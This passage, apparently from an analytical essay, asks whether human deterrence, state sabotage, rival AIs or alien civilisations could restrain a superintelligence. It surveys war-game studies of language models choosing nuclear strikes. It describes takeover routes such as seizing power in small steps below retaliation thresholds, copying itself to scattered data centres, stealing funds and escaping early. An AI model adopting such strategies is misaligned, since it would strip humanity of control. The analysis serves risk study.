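This threat of punishment is better at preventing extermination than at preventing disempowerment, because humans may not carry it out unless the alternative is worse. People who knew that a superintelligence was killing everyone would have nothing to lose by destroying the grid, but they might prefer to keep their electricity if they were only losing political control. A superintelligence that knew this could take power in small steps, none of them bad enough to justify a catastrophe.

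Automating retaliation could make it more believable. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It would be a poor choice against a superintelligence, which would be better at breaking into computers than the people who built the system. A false alarm could also destroy the grid for nothing.

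The threat weakens as the superintelligence prepares for it. Every copy of itself it stores elsewhere and every power station it shields reduces L. Salib and Goldstein also point out that punishment can't deter an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway.

### Sabotage before a superintelligence exists

Humans can threaten much more while a superintelligence is still being built in a data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments will sabotage one another's attempts to build one. A government would have reason to fear a rival's project, because a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

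This is mainly deterrence by denial, since a government that expects rivals to ruin its project has less reason to start one. The proposal describes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that a rival could take:

- Spy on the developers' messages, phones and buildings.
- Secretly damage the project, for example by bribing staff to tamper with the training data.
- Openly attack the cooling or power systems with malicious software.
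- Bomb the data centres or their power plants.
- Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Defending against all this would be hard. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs would also have years to attack it during construction.

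*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states already deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but that this standoff could easily turn into a wider war. It recommends that governments tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that kept the code they saw secret, would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. The standoff is meant to buy time for such arrangements, not to last for decades.

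Delaney tests the proposal by asking whether China could stop the United States from building a superintelligence alone, though the roles could be reversed. He breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
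3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development by at least six months. This may be too low, because the second claim requires actual attacks. If the threat worked perfectly, the United States would hold back and China would never need to carry it out. However, a six-month delay is much less than a lasting standoff.

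Detection is a problem for the first claim. China's spies are probably good enough to follow American progress, but Delaney reports that many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough could also leave too little time to react. Delaney thinks this is unlikely, because progress has been fairly steady and an acceleration lasting months or years would be visible.

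Another objection is that China has no obvious point at which to attack, because a developer can make its data centres and training runs a little bigger each month, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it knew that none would be shot down. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show the United States China's limits before either side did anything drastic.

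This reply is less convincing when attacks are secret. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer that blames a failed run on faulty software learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate, so secret sabotage can delay one project without deterring the next.

Fear of escalation could also stop China from acting at all, since bombing American soil might start a nuclear war. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Delaney thinks a negotiated slowdown is more likely if China also limits its own AI. If China attacked American data centres while expanding its own, the United States would have much more reason to retaliate.

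The amount of deterrence needed depends on how attractive the race is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, as do Katzke and Futerman, who argue that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower would also endanger the country that built it. Suppose a country values racing alone and keeping control of its AI at 4, mutual restraint at 3, and losing control at 0. If racing alone carries more than a 25% chance of losing control, its expected value is below 3, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. The same chance of successful sabotage would have the same effect. These payoffs are illustrative, but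 they suggest that even unreliable sabotage could help keep the peace between governments that already fear losing control.

### Why the threat lapses

Sabotage works because an AI project has a known location and belongs to a government that can call it off. An escaped superintelligence would have neither weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money, as North Korea has done, to pay for larger plans. They conclude that "there may be no wrestling back control". Bombing one data centre would destroy the copy there and leave the others running.

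The timing of sabotage also follows from the reasons for it. Katzke and Futerman point out that if rivals could still deter a country after it had built a superintelligence, the superintelligence would not give that country a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have much less reason to risk a war to stop it from being built. So either rivals must act before the superintelligence exists, or it is weaker than they feared.

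A threat of sabotage meant for an AI's owners could even lead the AI to escape sooner, if it was already able to. An AI in training that learned a foreign government might destroy its data centre would have the same reason to act early as one that expected its developer to shut it down.

### A balance of power among AIs

Once humans could no longer punish a superintelligence, only other AIs and perhaps alien civilisations could. A rival AI might attack the superintelligence while it was busy fighting humans, or attract humans fleeing from it, as in Thompson's model. The risk of either could protect people even if no AI cared about them.

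In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) argues that an AI with no rival yet might still hold back from seizing power, because it would have to create a rival to do so. He starts from a "jungle" economy, a model in which the strong can take whatever they want from the weak at no loss to themselves. In this model, an AI that wants ever more paperclips and is stronger than every human takes everything.

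But in his main argument the paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose goal is to gain power. The argument then has four steps:

1. The power-seeking AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI.
2. It would want different things and could always use more resources.
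3. It would therefore take the paperclip AI's resources too, leaving it unable to make any paperclips.
4. The paperclip AI foresees this and never creates it.

The paperclip AI would still create AIs to do research, because these would have no power to take its resources. It would have to get everything else by trade, so Gans concludes that humans could not end up worse off.

He doubts it would work for the paperclip AI to give its helper the goal of handing over whatever it seized, because the helper could never be sure that its job was finished and would keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. But he concedes that the danger returns if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals. Making copies of itself may be enough, since a thousand identical AIs whose goal is that paperclips exist are more powerful than one and have no reason to fight one another.

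Gans also treats losing control of the helper as certain. Suppose the paperclip AI owns a millionth of the world's resources and values every paperclip equally. Because it has so little to lose, it should gamble on the helper if there is more than a one in a million chance that the helper would seize the rest and hand everything over. Its restraint would also not stop a human or another AI from building a power-seeking AI.

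Gans ends by suggesting that AIs may respect property rights because they gain more from the protection than they would from violating those rights. A broader argument is that AIs would keep a common law that also protected humans. AIs of unequal strength would need rules about property and violence to deal with one another. A rule that let the strong rob the weak would threaten every AI but the strongest, and even the strongest might one day fall behind. An AI that robbed humans would also give other AIs a reason to distrust it.

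Equally strong powers can deter one another and still agree to divide what a weaker one owns. Suppose three AIs each hold 30% of the world's resources and humans hold 10%. If one AI seized the human share, it would have 40%, and the other two would have a reason to stop it. If they split it equally, each would have 33.3% and none would have gained on the others. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves from 1772 to 1795, until no Polish state was left.

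Gans's model can't represent such a deal because it rules out coalitions. A partial answer from the common-law argument is that the weakest AI should object if it fears being next. This helps humans most if AIs range gradually from weak to strong, with some not much stronger than people. If every AI is far stronger than any human, they can easily agree on a law that covers only AIs. Humans would then have to hope that the AIs could not agree on how to divide the gains, or that at least one of them cared about people.

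The AIs might also fight each other. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play a repeated game in which each agent chose to attack or do nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, and any attack ended the game. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents that did not know how long the game would last | 65% |
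| The same, with a third agent | 81.3% |
| Two agents that knew there would be ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that could send each other messages | 42.5% |

Much of the increase in wars with a third agent may come from having one more agent that could attack. If two agents choosing independently started a war in 65% of games, adding a third that behaved the same way would raise the figure to about 79%. Messages helped even though the agents didn't have to keep their promises.

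The game is a poor test of deterrence because it ended before anyone could retaliate. It is better evidence that these models often attack first when they could gain from it or risk being attacked themselves. In the version where players could not send messages and did not know how long the game would last, nearly all the wars began in the first round.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers that could threaten and retaliate against each other. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The roughly 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

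Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, including alerts and demonstrations as well as attacks. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of those that reached the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

These figures mostly measure compellence, the use of a threat to make an opponent give way. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the opponent has to retreat in public. Successful deterrence leaves no event to count, because the opponent never makes the move.

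Payne also reports that credible threats on both sides sped up escalation. The evidence for this is thin. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility and the game was over in seven turns. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signals.

The effect of deadlines was clearer. GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, as its opponents learned that it would not act on its threats. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time and always used at least tactical nuclear weapons. Payne could not fully separate the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, but Chupilkin's agents also fought more if they knew when the game would end. An AI that knew its retirement date might be similarly hard to deter.

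The study's design probably made the models look more warlike than they were. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, the game rewarded aggression and included random accidents that could only make an action more severe. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of moving up one to three steps. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of games, but actions at that level or above made up at most 11% of any model's choices.

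In a much larger test, models chose nuclear weapons less often and behaved less consistently. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Gemini chose to use them most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

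Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer each time for only 43% of the escalation questions. Payne ran each pairing only once in each scenario, so another run could have gone differently. Inconsistency is also a problem for deterrence, because a threat that deters an AI once may not deter it again.

Current models may not weigh how much a threat would harm them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes preliminary tests in which some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are rare in the text the models learn from. The condition qL > R + H − K − V assumes an agent that can tell pointless threats from real ones, as a superintelligence presumably could.

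Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the threat of retaliation. Nine models each advised a country with nuclear weapons in a conflict with a country that had none. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds, in which tension rose, and each model chose the final move. A nuclear launch would destroy the other country and guarantee victory. In one version, the model's side controlled 55% of a disputed resource and its opponent 10%, so it would have won without launching.

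| Model | Launches when already winning, in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |

This is the closest of these experiments to a superintelligence facing helpless humans, because q is zero and the models gain almost nothing except certainty. But the instructions described it as an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and never mentioned civilians. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about using nuclear weapons.

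The models that held back faced no threat of retaliation. Claude Sonnet launched in only 1 of the 13 English runs in which it used moral words such as "civilians", compared with 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. This restraint was easily changed by telling the model which language to reason in. In a separate test using an English prompt, an instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese lowered it to 37%.

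## Other civilisations in space

If a superintelligence defeated every rival on Earth, there might still be civilisations elsewhere in space. It might want to destroy them too, or they might be the only ones left who could punish it for what it had done on Earth. Nobody has found any sign of such civilisations, so arguments about them rely on physics, game theory and comparisons with the Cold War.

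### How far it could reach

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what one civilisation would need in order to settle every galaxy within its reach. They kept to known physics and assumed that engineers will eventually automate any task and copy anything nature can do. Their plan has three stages:

1. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They mine the planet and turn it into collectors orbiting the Sun, which power more mining. After 31 years they have taken the whole planet apart and built a Dyson sphere.
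2. The Dyson sphere powers the launch of probes to other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself, and a rocket to slow it down. Thirty grams is a guess, but a one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns.
3. On arrival, the machine lands on an asteroid or planet, builds another Dyson sphere and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

| Speed of the probes (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Share of the 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe | Time the Dyson sphere needs to power the launches |
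|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 0.07% | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 762 million | 0.4% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.4% | 2 hours 20 minutes |

If each probe weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, powering the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years. That is still very short compared with the billions of years the probes would spend travelling.

The expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies away too fast for the probes to reach them. Even for probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light, more than 97% of bright galaxies are permanently out of reach. If intelligent life exists in any of them, a superintelligence could never eliminate all other intelligence.

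A superintelligence would also have little to fear from most of the galaxies it can't reach. If its probes can't reach a galaxy by leaving today, equally fast probes leaving that galaxy today can't reach it either. But two expanding civilisations could meet in between. If both expanded at 99% of the speed of light, they could meet even if their homes were almost twice as far apart as either could travel alone. A sphere twice as wide holds eight times as many galaxies, or about 19% of the total. The two could fight over the galaxies between them, but neither could reach the other's home.

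Reaching a galaxy is easier than destroying all the intelligent life in it. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024), in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, simulated civilisations that spread through a galaxy and fought when they met. The dominant ones left large gaps between their colonies, where small civilisations survived. This result depends on how the simulated colonists spread. Sending probes to nearly every star, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, would leave fewer places to survive.

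Older civilisations could have sent probes here by the same methods. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. None seems to have arrived. This makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they could have come from so many places.

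*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) takes account of how little scientists know about the origins of life and intelligence, and concludes that there is a substantial chance we are alone, perhaps even in the observable universe. If so, a superintelligence built on Earth could not harm any aliens or be judged by them.

### The dark forest

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave a more frightening explanation for the silence in *The Dark Forest* (2008). He compared the universe to a forest at night, in which every civilisation is an armed hunter that keeps quiet and shoots whatever it finds. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, set out the premises this argument needs:

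1. Every civilisation puts its own survival first.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed.
3. Nobody can enforce a promise between civilisations.
4. A civilisation can't tell whether another is friendly, because a hostile one could send the same messages.
5. Messages travel no faster than light, so an exchange can take centuries.
6. A weak civilisation may advance suddenly and overtake a strong one before the next message arrives.
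7. Once two civilisations have found each other, striking first can greatly improve a civilisation's chance of survival.

Liu concludes that a civilisation should hide and destroy any other it finds. In the novel, fear makes an attack more likely, as it does for Schelling's householder and burglar.

Ou finds that the case for hiding is much stronger than the case for striking. Hiding makes sense if there are some hostile civilisations, if broadcasting makes it easier for them to find you, and if extinction would be far worse than the loss of any benefits from contact. Striking requires more. Let s be the chance that a strike succeeds, P the chance that the other side will strike, E the loss from extinction and K the cost of striking. A civilisation that waits has an expected loss of PsE. If it strikes and fails, the other side strikes back, so its expected loss is (1 − s)sE + K. Striking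 is better when

P > 1 − s + K / (sE)

When striking takes negligible resources, a civilisation whose strikes work 70% of the time should strike first only if it thinks the other side is more than 30% likely to attack. If its strikes work 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 5%. Mutual fear doesn't escalate to certain war when the original danger is below the threshold, as in Schelling's game. This calculation doesn't use the premise about limited matter.

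Ou also simulated civilisations that grew at different rates and used these formulas to decide what to do. Those that were not hostile by nature attacked 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times weaker, 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. Removing every hostile civilisation made almost no difference. The strong attacked because the weak might grow and could do little to retaliate. When Ou raised the attacker's loss from making a strike from 0.05% to 5% of its loss from extinction, these attacks nearly stopped.

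In another version, where successful strategies spread by imitation, striking first usually died out. Most of the civilisations that strikers found had not detected the strikers, so attacking them removed little danger and risked revealing the attacker. Together, the two versions show that whether striking first is worthwhile depends on the resources it takes, how unequal the two sides are and who else might notice. Ou chose the settings in both versions, and neither is evidence about the real universe.

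The lack of detected signals from other civilisations is weak evidence for Liu's theory. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that such an explanation has to apply to almost every civilisation, because a universe full of them would still be noisy even if 99% fell silent. In Ou's simulation of growing civilisations, about 10% of the established ones typically kept broadcasting.

### The danger of retaliation

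Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, replies that attacking would be a reckless gamble. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Korhonen starts from the worst case, in which neither side can convince the other that it is peaceful.

The dark forest argument reminds him of Cold War proposals for preventive war. In 1954 an American military study group suggested to President Eisenhower that the United States should provoke a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the American mainland. The United States rejected such plans partly because it couldn't be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon, and losing even one city would have been a disaster.

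An attacker in space would face the same difficulty with much older information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. Light from the victim would take 200 years to reach the attacker, and a weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light would take another 200 years to reach the victim. By the time it arrived, the victim would have had at least 400 years to develop beyond what the attacker saw. With 100,000 civilisations, this delay would be almost 900 years.

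Korhonen thinks 100 to 200 years might be enough for humanity to establish a permanent home in space. Automation could shorten this, since Armstrong and Sandberg allow only 31 years for taking Mercury apart. By the time an attack reached a young industrial planet, its inhabitants might already have sent probes to other stars.

The attacker might also misjudge the victim's strength from the start. Korhonen imagines a 16th-century captain who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and decides his galleon is safe. An advanced civilisation might even imitate a primitive one as bait, to find out which of its neighbours are dangerous.

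Any survivors would know that somebody had tried to exterminate them. Korhonen writes that 5,000 survivors could grow to seven billion people in little more than 700 years at 1% a year. It would take about 1,400 years at that rate, or about 700 at 2%. His point holds either way, since an attacker that wanted lasting safety would have gained very little time.

Other civilisations might see the attack and decide to destroy the attacker before it could do the same to them. The most likely witnesses are colonies of the victim's species or the attacker's. Colonies of the attacker's species might be especially alarmed, because they want the same kinds of planets as the attacker and could suffer in any retaliation against it.

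To escape punishment, the attacker must therefore find every important target, hit them all with enough force, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no witnesses able and willing to attack it. Korhonen multiplies the chances of these four conditions:

chance of punishment = 1 − (found × hit × destroyed × no hostile witnesses)

If the attacker is 95% certain of each, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of punishment. At 90% certainty, the chance of punishment is 34%.

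Korhonen takes his benchmark for an adequate deterrent from nuclear strategy. One study assumed that the United States and Russia could deter each other if each could destroy any ten of the other's cities. The ten largest American cities held 24.5 million people, about 8% of the country's population. Others have argued that about a million deaths would be enough. Korhonen concludes that a threat equal to 1% to 10% of total destruction should deter an attacker. An 18.5% chance of retaliation that would destroy the attacker completely is well above that range.

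### Testing Korhonen's figures

The result depends heavily on how certain the attacker can be, and Korhonen leaves readers to judge whether 90% or 95% is realistic. At 99.9% certainty for each condition, the chance of punishment falls to about 0.4%, which is below his range. The chance drops below 10% once the attacker is 97.4% certain of each condition, and below 1% at 99.75%.

Greater intelligence alone might not make an attacker certain of destroying a distant civilisation. A superintelligence would see only where its target was when the light left. If the target could build probes like Armstrong and Sandberg's, the attacker would also have to find every 30-gram machine that had left before the weapon arrived. It could be 99.9% certain of destroying a planet and still not know whether the civilisation had survived elsewhere.

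Korhonen also treats the four conditions as independent, but good information about the target would probably help with several of them at once. With each condition 95% certain, the chance of punishment would range from 5%, if they always failed together, to 20%, if no two ever did. His 18.5% is therefore close to the maximum. That figure also assumes that punishment follows whenever a condition fails, though he admits that survivors might never be able to strike back, or might prefer not to attract attention again.

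Another omission is the danger of waiting. Suppose a neighbour that is not attacked has a 0.1% chance per century of destroying the potential attacker. The table shows how long the attacker could wait before the cumulative risk equalled the risk of attacking.

| Certainty of each condition | Chance of punishment | Waiting time with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 42,000 years |
| 95% | 18.5% | 20,500 years |
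| 99% | 3.9% | 4,000 years |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 400 years |

All these periods are short compared with the age of the galaxy, so a civilisation that planned far enough ahead might decide to attack even if it was only 90% certain. But the comparison overstates the case for attacking, because destroying one neighbour leaves any others in place, and they may now be more hostile. The civilisation could also use the time to settle other stars, after which no single neighbour could easily destroy it.

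That kind of expansion weakens Korhonen's deterrent too. One fast projectile could ruin a civilisation that lives on a single planet, but a superintelligence spread evenly over a thousand stars would lose only a thousandth of what it had. An 18.5% chance of that is an expected loss of about 0.02%. In the first section's inequality, this makes L small and leaves q unchanged. Korhonen is considering civilisations confined to one star, which he thinks are the most likely to attack because they have the most to fear. A superintelligence might be confined to one star only for its first few decades.

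For stronger civilisations, he assumes that anyone with nothing to fear has no reason to destroy others. He argues that they could get materials more safely from asteroids and gas giants, and could profit from trade. But Soares's answer about Earth also applies here: an indifferent AI can take both the asteroids and the inhabited planet. Nobody has seen a civilisation that strips every star system it reaches. This suggests that such civilisations are rare or far away, but it isn't evidence of how a new civilisation would behave.

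Korhonen's argument is therefore strongest for two civilisations of similar strength, each with one vulnerable home. It gives much less reason to think that a weak civilisation would be safe from a neighbouring superintelligence that has already spread.

### Attacks nobody can trace

Gwern's *Colder Wars* argues that a first strike would be even more tempting in space than it was early in the Cold War. Nuclear weapons made striking first tempting because they could arrive from any direction, with little warning, and do enormous damage that no defence could prevent. According to Gwern, all of this would be even more true in space, where an attacker could use asteroids or other objects moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

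By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne projectile moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. At 99% of the speed of light, it carries about 20 times the yield of all those weapons. Blowing up the projectile just before it arrived would not help much, because the pieces would keep moving at nearly the same speed.

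A victim could prepare to retaliate. Gwern suggests a fleet hidden in deep space that listens for broadcasts from home and attacks if they stop. But the fleet would have to know whom to attack. On Earth, satellites can track a missile back to its launch site, and the mix of isotopes in fallout can identify the country that made a bomb. An attacker in space could make itself harder to trace by striking with an icy body from the outer part of the victim's own system, such as the Kuiper belt beyond Neptune in ours. It could also take an object from a third civilisation's system, so that the victim's fleet destroyed the wrong party.

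The difficulty of tracing attacks is a serious problem for Korhonen's argument. If victims and witnesses could trace only one attack in ten, his 18.5% chance of punishment would fall to about 1.9%, near the bottom of the range he thinks would deter an attack. At 99.9% certainty for each condition, the chance would fall from 0.4% to 0.04%.

Even if an attack is hard to stop, it may be easy to trace. An object that crosses from another star at high speed follows an almost straight path, so its direction suggests where it came from, and astronomers might see the burst of energy that launched it. The path of an object from the victim's own outer system would not reveal the attacker's home star, but the attacker would have to go there and accelerate it, close to the victim's telescopes. Gwern accepts that defenders might see an attack coming from far away and could have stronger lasers, thicker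 armour and better cooling than an attacking fleet. He is unsure who would win, but assumes for the sake of argument that defenders would not.

The faster the weapon, the less warning its target would have. If a weapon were launched from 200 light-years away at half the speed of light, light from the launch would arrive 200 years before the weapon. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to two years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a ship so fast that its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before it did. The paper presents such sudden threats as a strong motive for civilisations to hide or strike first.

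At that speed, however, the ship could hardly steer. With an acceleration about equal to Earth's gravity, it could move sideways less than 50,000 km in a year, about four times the width of the Earth. An attacker can predict a planet's position years in advance, but not that of a space station that changes course at random. The fastest weapons would therefore be very good at destroying planets but much worse at hunting down survivors.

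An attacker that wants to stay anonymous also needs other suspects. If the victim knows of only one neighbour, it can guess who attacked. If there are hundreds, the attacker can hide among them, but any of them might have seen the launch. A civilisation that the attacker framed would have a strong reason to find out who was responsible.

### Neighbours nobody has found

An attacker can't know how many undetected civilisations might witness its attack. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined 16 analyses of when to strike first and found that ten assumed a fixed list of players. In one of these, Kuusela and Roy conclude that a strong civilisation may attack a growing one if it expects to fall behind and doubts the other's intentions, but their model assumes that every civilisation knows where all the others are.

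Dam asks what happens if a civilisation can never be sure it has found all its neighbours. In his main example, it has found one that is certain to attack it repeatedly. Each attack has a 99% chance of destroying the civilisation, and the civilisation's own strike has a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour. Even without attacks, the civilisation has only a 90% chance of surviving each period. If nobody else is involved, striking is clearly better, because the civilisation is then present at the start of 2.63 out of three periods on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing.

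An unseen civilisation could reverse this. It might punish the striker, protect a civilisation that held back, or destroy the dangerous neighbour itself. Dam proves that striking is sure to remain the better choice on average only if the chance that an unseen civilisation acts is no greater than

m / (m + a(n − 1))

Here m is the advantage of striking when nobody else acts (0.72 periods), a is the chance of surviving a period without attacks (0.9), and n is the number of periods after the first (2). With these values, the limit is about 44.5%. It falls to 39.8% when n is 6 and to 3.9% when n is 200. Dam shows that the limit is always below 50%, whether the choice is to strike, cooperate or do neither.

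Above the limit, whether striking is right depends on what the unseen civilisations would do. Striking could still be right, but a civilisation could hold beliefs about them under which it was a mistake. The very low limit over 200 periods requires unseen helpers that can make survival almost certain. If nobody would help, the limit stays at about 47%.

Dam's analysis also weakens Korhonen's case for restraint, because witnesses don't always make an attack more dangerous. In one example, a civilisation reveals itself to a weak enemy by striking a harmless neighbour. The weak enemy attacks first and usually fails. A stronger enemy, which has only one attack to use, now thinks the striker may already be dead and attacks somebody else. On average, the striker is alive at the start of 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing. This requires an unusual combination of enemies,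 but the striker can't rule it out from anything it can observe.

Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker argued in 2024 that the same uncertainty is a reason for restraint, an argument Dam also discusses. If one civilisation exists nearby, there are probably many others that nobody has seen. Something must have stopped them from attacking, so a newcomer has no need to strike first. Jebari and Asker leave open what stopped them. If the reason is that everyone hides, that would not protect a civilisation that had already been found.

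### Would anyone avenge humanity?

Alien civilisations might punish an AI for killing the humans who made it. According to Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, they would probably be strong enough to do so. Human technology is so recent that most other civilisations are likely to be much older and far more powerful. But this compares them with present-day humans, and a superintelligence might quickly close much of the gap if technology has limits that older civilisations have already reached.

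Whether other civilisations would want to punish a superintelligence for destroying humanity depends on their values. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilisations, which value only their own interests, from universalist ones, which value something such as life or happiness equally wherever it occurs. A universalist civilisation might try to protect humans or punish the superintelligence for killing them. A selfish one would act only if it expected to benefit, most likely by removing a dangerous neighbour.

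Fear of attack by aliens would give a superintelligence a reason to keep humans alive only if the aliens would treat it better for doing so. If they attacked every expanding superintelligence, sparing humans would not prevent the attack. They might be less hostile to one that spared humans, because its treatment of humans would be evidence of how it would treat other weaker beings. But an AI that knew this could keep just a few people alive to make a good impression.

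Aliens would also have to know what had happened. Humans have been leaking radio signals for about a century, so only civilisations within about 100 light-years could have picked them up. If the signals stopped, observers might not be able to tell whether an AI had killed everyone, humans had destroyed themselves, or people had switched to technology that leaks less radio.

Other civilisations might have little time to judge an AI that had destroyed humanity. Suppose the AI killed everyone on Earth and launched its first probes at the same moment. The news would reach a civilisation 100 light-years away after 100 years. Probes at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about one year after the news, and probes at half the speed of light would arrive 100 years after it. A fast-expanding AI could reach the civilisation before it had prepared a response, and the AI would have copies elsewhere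 by the time the civilisation's weapons reached Earth.

Each civilisation might also leave the job to somebody else. Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, study several games drawn from Liu's novels. One is a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if a single player acts but nobody wants to be the one who pays. Dam reports their result that, as the number of players grows, the chance that at least one of them acts approaches

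1 − c/v

In a volunteer's dilemma, every player gains if somebody acts, but whoever acts also loses something by doing so. Navarro and Pereau apply this to destroying a planet that somebody has discovered, but it also applies to punishing an AI. If the civilisation that acted lost a tenth of what each civilisation would gain, somebody would act about 90% of the time. If it lost nine-tenths, the chance would be only about 10%, however many civilisations were watching. War with a superintelligence would probably bring heavy losses, and a selfish civilisation far from the superintelligence's path would gain little.

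We have seen no sign of other civilisations, which makes it even less likely that one nearby is able and willing to punish an AI for destroying intelligent life. An old civilisation that wanted to police the galaxy has had plenty of time to spread through it. One could be watching unseen, but it would have made no threat, so an AI could only guess that it was there and would retaliate.

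## Comparative advantage and trade with weaker agents

A superintelligence with nothing to fear from other beings might still keep them alive because it wanted what they made. Their value to it alive is V in the first section's inequality. The usual reason for expecting V to be large is comparative advantage, a theorem about international trade.

In 1817, the English economist David Ricardo used the idea of comparative advantage to show that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs only 90 and 80. Portugal is better at both, but its lead is bigger in wine. If England makes the cloth for both countries and Portugal makes the wine, England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10.

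### An AI and a town

The same reasoning applies to an AI that is far better than people at everything. In this invented example, an AI and a human town can each do research or make machine parts.

| | AI, using 1 MWh of electricity | Town, in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Research, if it makes nothing else | 100 units | 1 unit |
| Parts, if it makes nothing else | 1,000 | 50 |
| Research given up for each part | 0.1 | 0.02 |

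The last row shows each side's opportunity cost, which is what it gives up to make a part. The town gives up less, so it has a comparative advantage in parts, even though the AI can make far more of them.

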